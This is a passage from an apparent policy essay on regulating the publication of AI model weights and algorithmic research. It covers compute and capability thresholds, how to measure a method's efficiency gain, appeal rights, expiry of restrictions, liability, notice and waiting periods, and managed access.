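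The more promising proposals use the two thresholds in sequence. The California report concludes that computation may work best as an easy first filter for identifying developers who deserve closer attention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes keeping computation as the trigger for a pause and using broad capability tests to adjust the threshold over time. For releases, a regulator could let developers publish any model below 10²² FLOP without review and test the larger ones. Small developers would then know before they began training that they could publish without review, and the regulator could lower the limit if small models became unexpectedly capable.

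### What could "materially speeds" mean as a number?

The contribution rule sets its threshold at half the computation, and a legislature could choose another figure. It would first have to decide how to measure the saving. Gundlach and colleagues use a definition that a law could borrow. If training a model by an old method takes C FLOP, and a new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C) FLOP, then f(C) is the new method's gain at that scale. A law could call a method material if

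f(10²⁴) ≥ 2.

The definition has to include scale because some methods, including the Chinchilla rule, have most of their advantage only in large training runs.

A threshold of a twofold gain would have restricted very few of the ideas behind today's models. Most of the single changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than that. They also collected published estimates, which include gains of 1.68 times for better tokenisers, which divide text into pieces for the model, and 2 times for mixture-of-experts designs. They extrapolate gains of 3.7 times for Chinchilla and 352 times for the move from LSTMs to early transformers. The threshold would therefore restrict the most important papers and exempt most others, if someone measured the gain correctly before publication.

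A saving in computation may mean less to legislators than a saving in time. If methods normally improve by a factor of r each year, a method with a gain of k is worth ln(k) / ln(r) years of progress. At the common estimate of r = 3, the threefold paper is worth one year. But a ban is supposed to slow research down. Scher guesses, very informally, that effort on leading AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If r fell to 1.2 as a result, the same paper would be worth

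ln(3) / ln(1.2) ≈ 6 years.

A regulator who wanted to keep each paper's effect below one year would then have to lower the threshold from 3 to 1.2. A more effective ban would therefore have to restrict smaller advances.

Small steps are also the hardest to treat fairly, because each may matter only in combination with others. Twenty-one papers that each save 20% make a hundredfold cut only if the savings fully multiply, and evidence suggests they wouldn't. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured separately multiply to 21.7, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, about two-thirds of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale. If the papers' savings fell short by the same proportion, a hundredfold cut would take 31 papers instead of 21, which would delay the problem but not remove it.

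No single author among the 31 has done much, and whoever wrote the fourth paper can't know that 27 more will follow, so sending that person to prison would be unjust. A regulator could instead keep a running total for each line of research and add the whole line to the controlled list when the total reached the threshold. Earlier authors would have done nothing wrong, and later ones would know they needed a licence. Some progress would become public before the listing took effect, but the regulator could offset it by lowering the training limit slightly.

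Keeping that total would require monitoring many small groups. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that half would still have been possible if nobody could use more than eight H100s. A rule that covered only the largest companies could miss much of what it was meant to restrict.

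### Who should decide, and for how long?

Developers now mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model. As the Centre for Future Generations points out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A technical agency could apply a common standard and run the tests, but it shouldn't make the final decision. It would tend to refuse too often, because the public would blame it for a disastrous release but rarely for a discovery that a refusal prevented.

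Under MIRI's draft, researchers could ask the Research Controls division where the boundaries lie and request changes. But only governments could use the dispute procedure, so a researcher who disagreed with the division's answer would have to persuade a government to take up the case. Domestic law could give researchers a proper appeal. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

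A bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress gives courts a much larger role. Only the Commerce Department could ask to halt a model, and federal judges in Washington would decide, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Independent evaluators would judge the danger, though Truthout notes that AI companies might pay their salaries. This process protects developers well against an arbitrary official. The government would have to show an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control, as The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports. That test would be of little use to a ban, because a model that would help someone build a superintelligence in three years poses no imminent risk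 of that kind.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which Scher cites, is a closer model for a ban on papers. It lets the US government stop inventors from publishing patent applications that threaten national security. A secrecy order normally lasts a year unless officials renew it, and the inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation. But an expiry date can be a weak limit, since officials have kept thousands of orders in force by renewing them.

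Expiry dates protect researchers from restrictions that are no longer needed, but letting a restriction lapse by mistake may do permanent damage. Barnett warns that governments may not recognise a point of no return until after they have passed it, which is an argument against automatic expiry for the strongest models. That argument is weaker for papers, because most methods become obsolete or somebody else rediscovers them. Restrictions on methods could reasonably end after a year unless the regulator gave fresh reasons, while restrictions on weights stayed in place until a review found the model safe to release. MIRI's draft schedules review conferences every three years, which is too infrequent for either purpose, since at r = 3 methods would improve 27-fold between conferences.

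Exemptions for safety work should depend on who receives the work, not on whether it is called safety work. For the interpretability tool, that would mean a licence to share it with vetted safety researchers. Scher suggests that researchers in high-risk fields could register their plans with inspectors in advance, and that automated checks could make this much faster than the ethics reviews medical researchers face. Registration would keep researchers from spending a year on something they could not publish. But Scher concedes that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to, so researchers would need a second review once they had results.

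### Measures short of forbidding publication

Liability is the least restrictive alternative, because it leaves developers free to publish and makes them pay if harm follows. It works best for harm that a company can afford. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion. But a company worth $10 billion can pay at most $10 billion, so its expected cost is only $1 million, a thousandth of the expected harm. Courts would also struggle to divide the blame among 31 authors, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Liability could still make companies more careful about hacking and fraud.

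Requiring developers to notify the regulator before a release would put little burden on them. The regulator could then test a new model, or recalculate the training limit before a new method became public. But without the power to stop the release, the regulator would sometimes learn of a disaster in advance and be unable to prevent it.

A waiting period adds some of that power. For example, a developer might have to wait 90 days, after which publication would be lawful unless the regulator had persuaded a court to forbid it. This places the burden of proof on the government and prevents officials from blocking a paper by ignoring it. The delay itself achieves little, since a method that advances research by a year would still do so if published three months later. For weights, 90 days would probably be enough to run standard tests, but not to discover everything people might eventually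 do with the model.

Managed access goes further by limiting who may use a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that current thresholds mostly concern what developers must do and hardly address who else may obtain a capability. It suggests using the same thresholds and tests to sort users into tiers. This approach suits weights, which a developer can keep on its own machines, better than it suits methods. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure, and a researcher who has read a paper can explain its main idea in conversation.

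Outright prohibition is easiest to justify for the weights of the strongest private models, because notice and waiting periods do nothing after the weights are released, and managed access already gives the public much of the benefit. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. For a paper that modestly reduces the compute needed for training, notice and a small cut in the training limit would usually be enough. A paper describing an advance as large as the transformer would be worth prohibiting if a regulator recognised its importance in time, and a waiting period would at least give the regulator a chance to do so.
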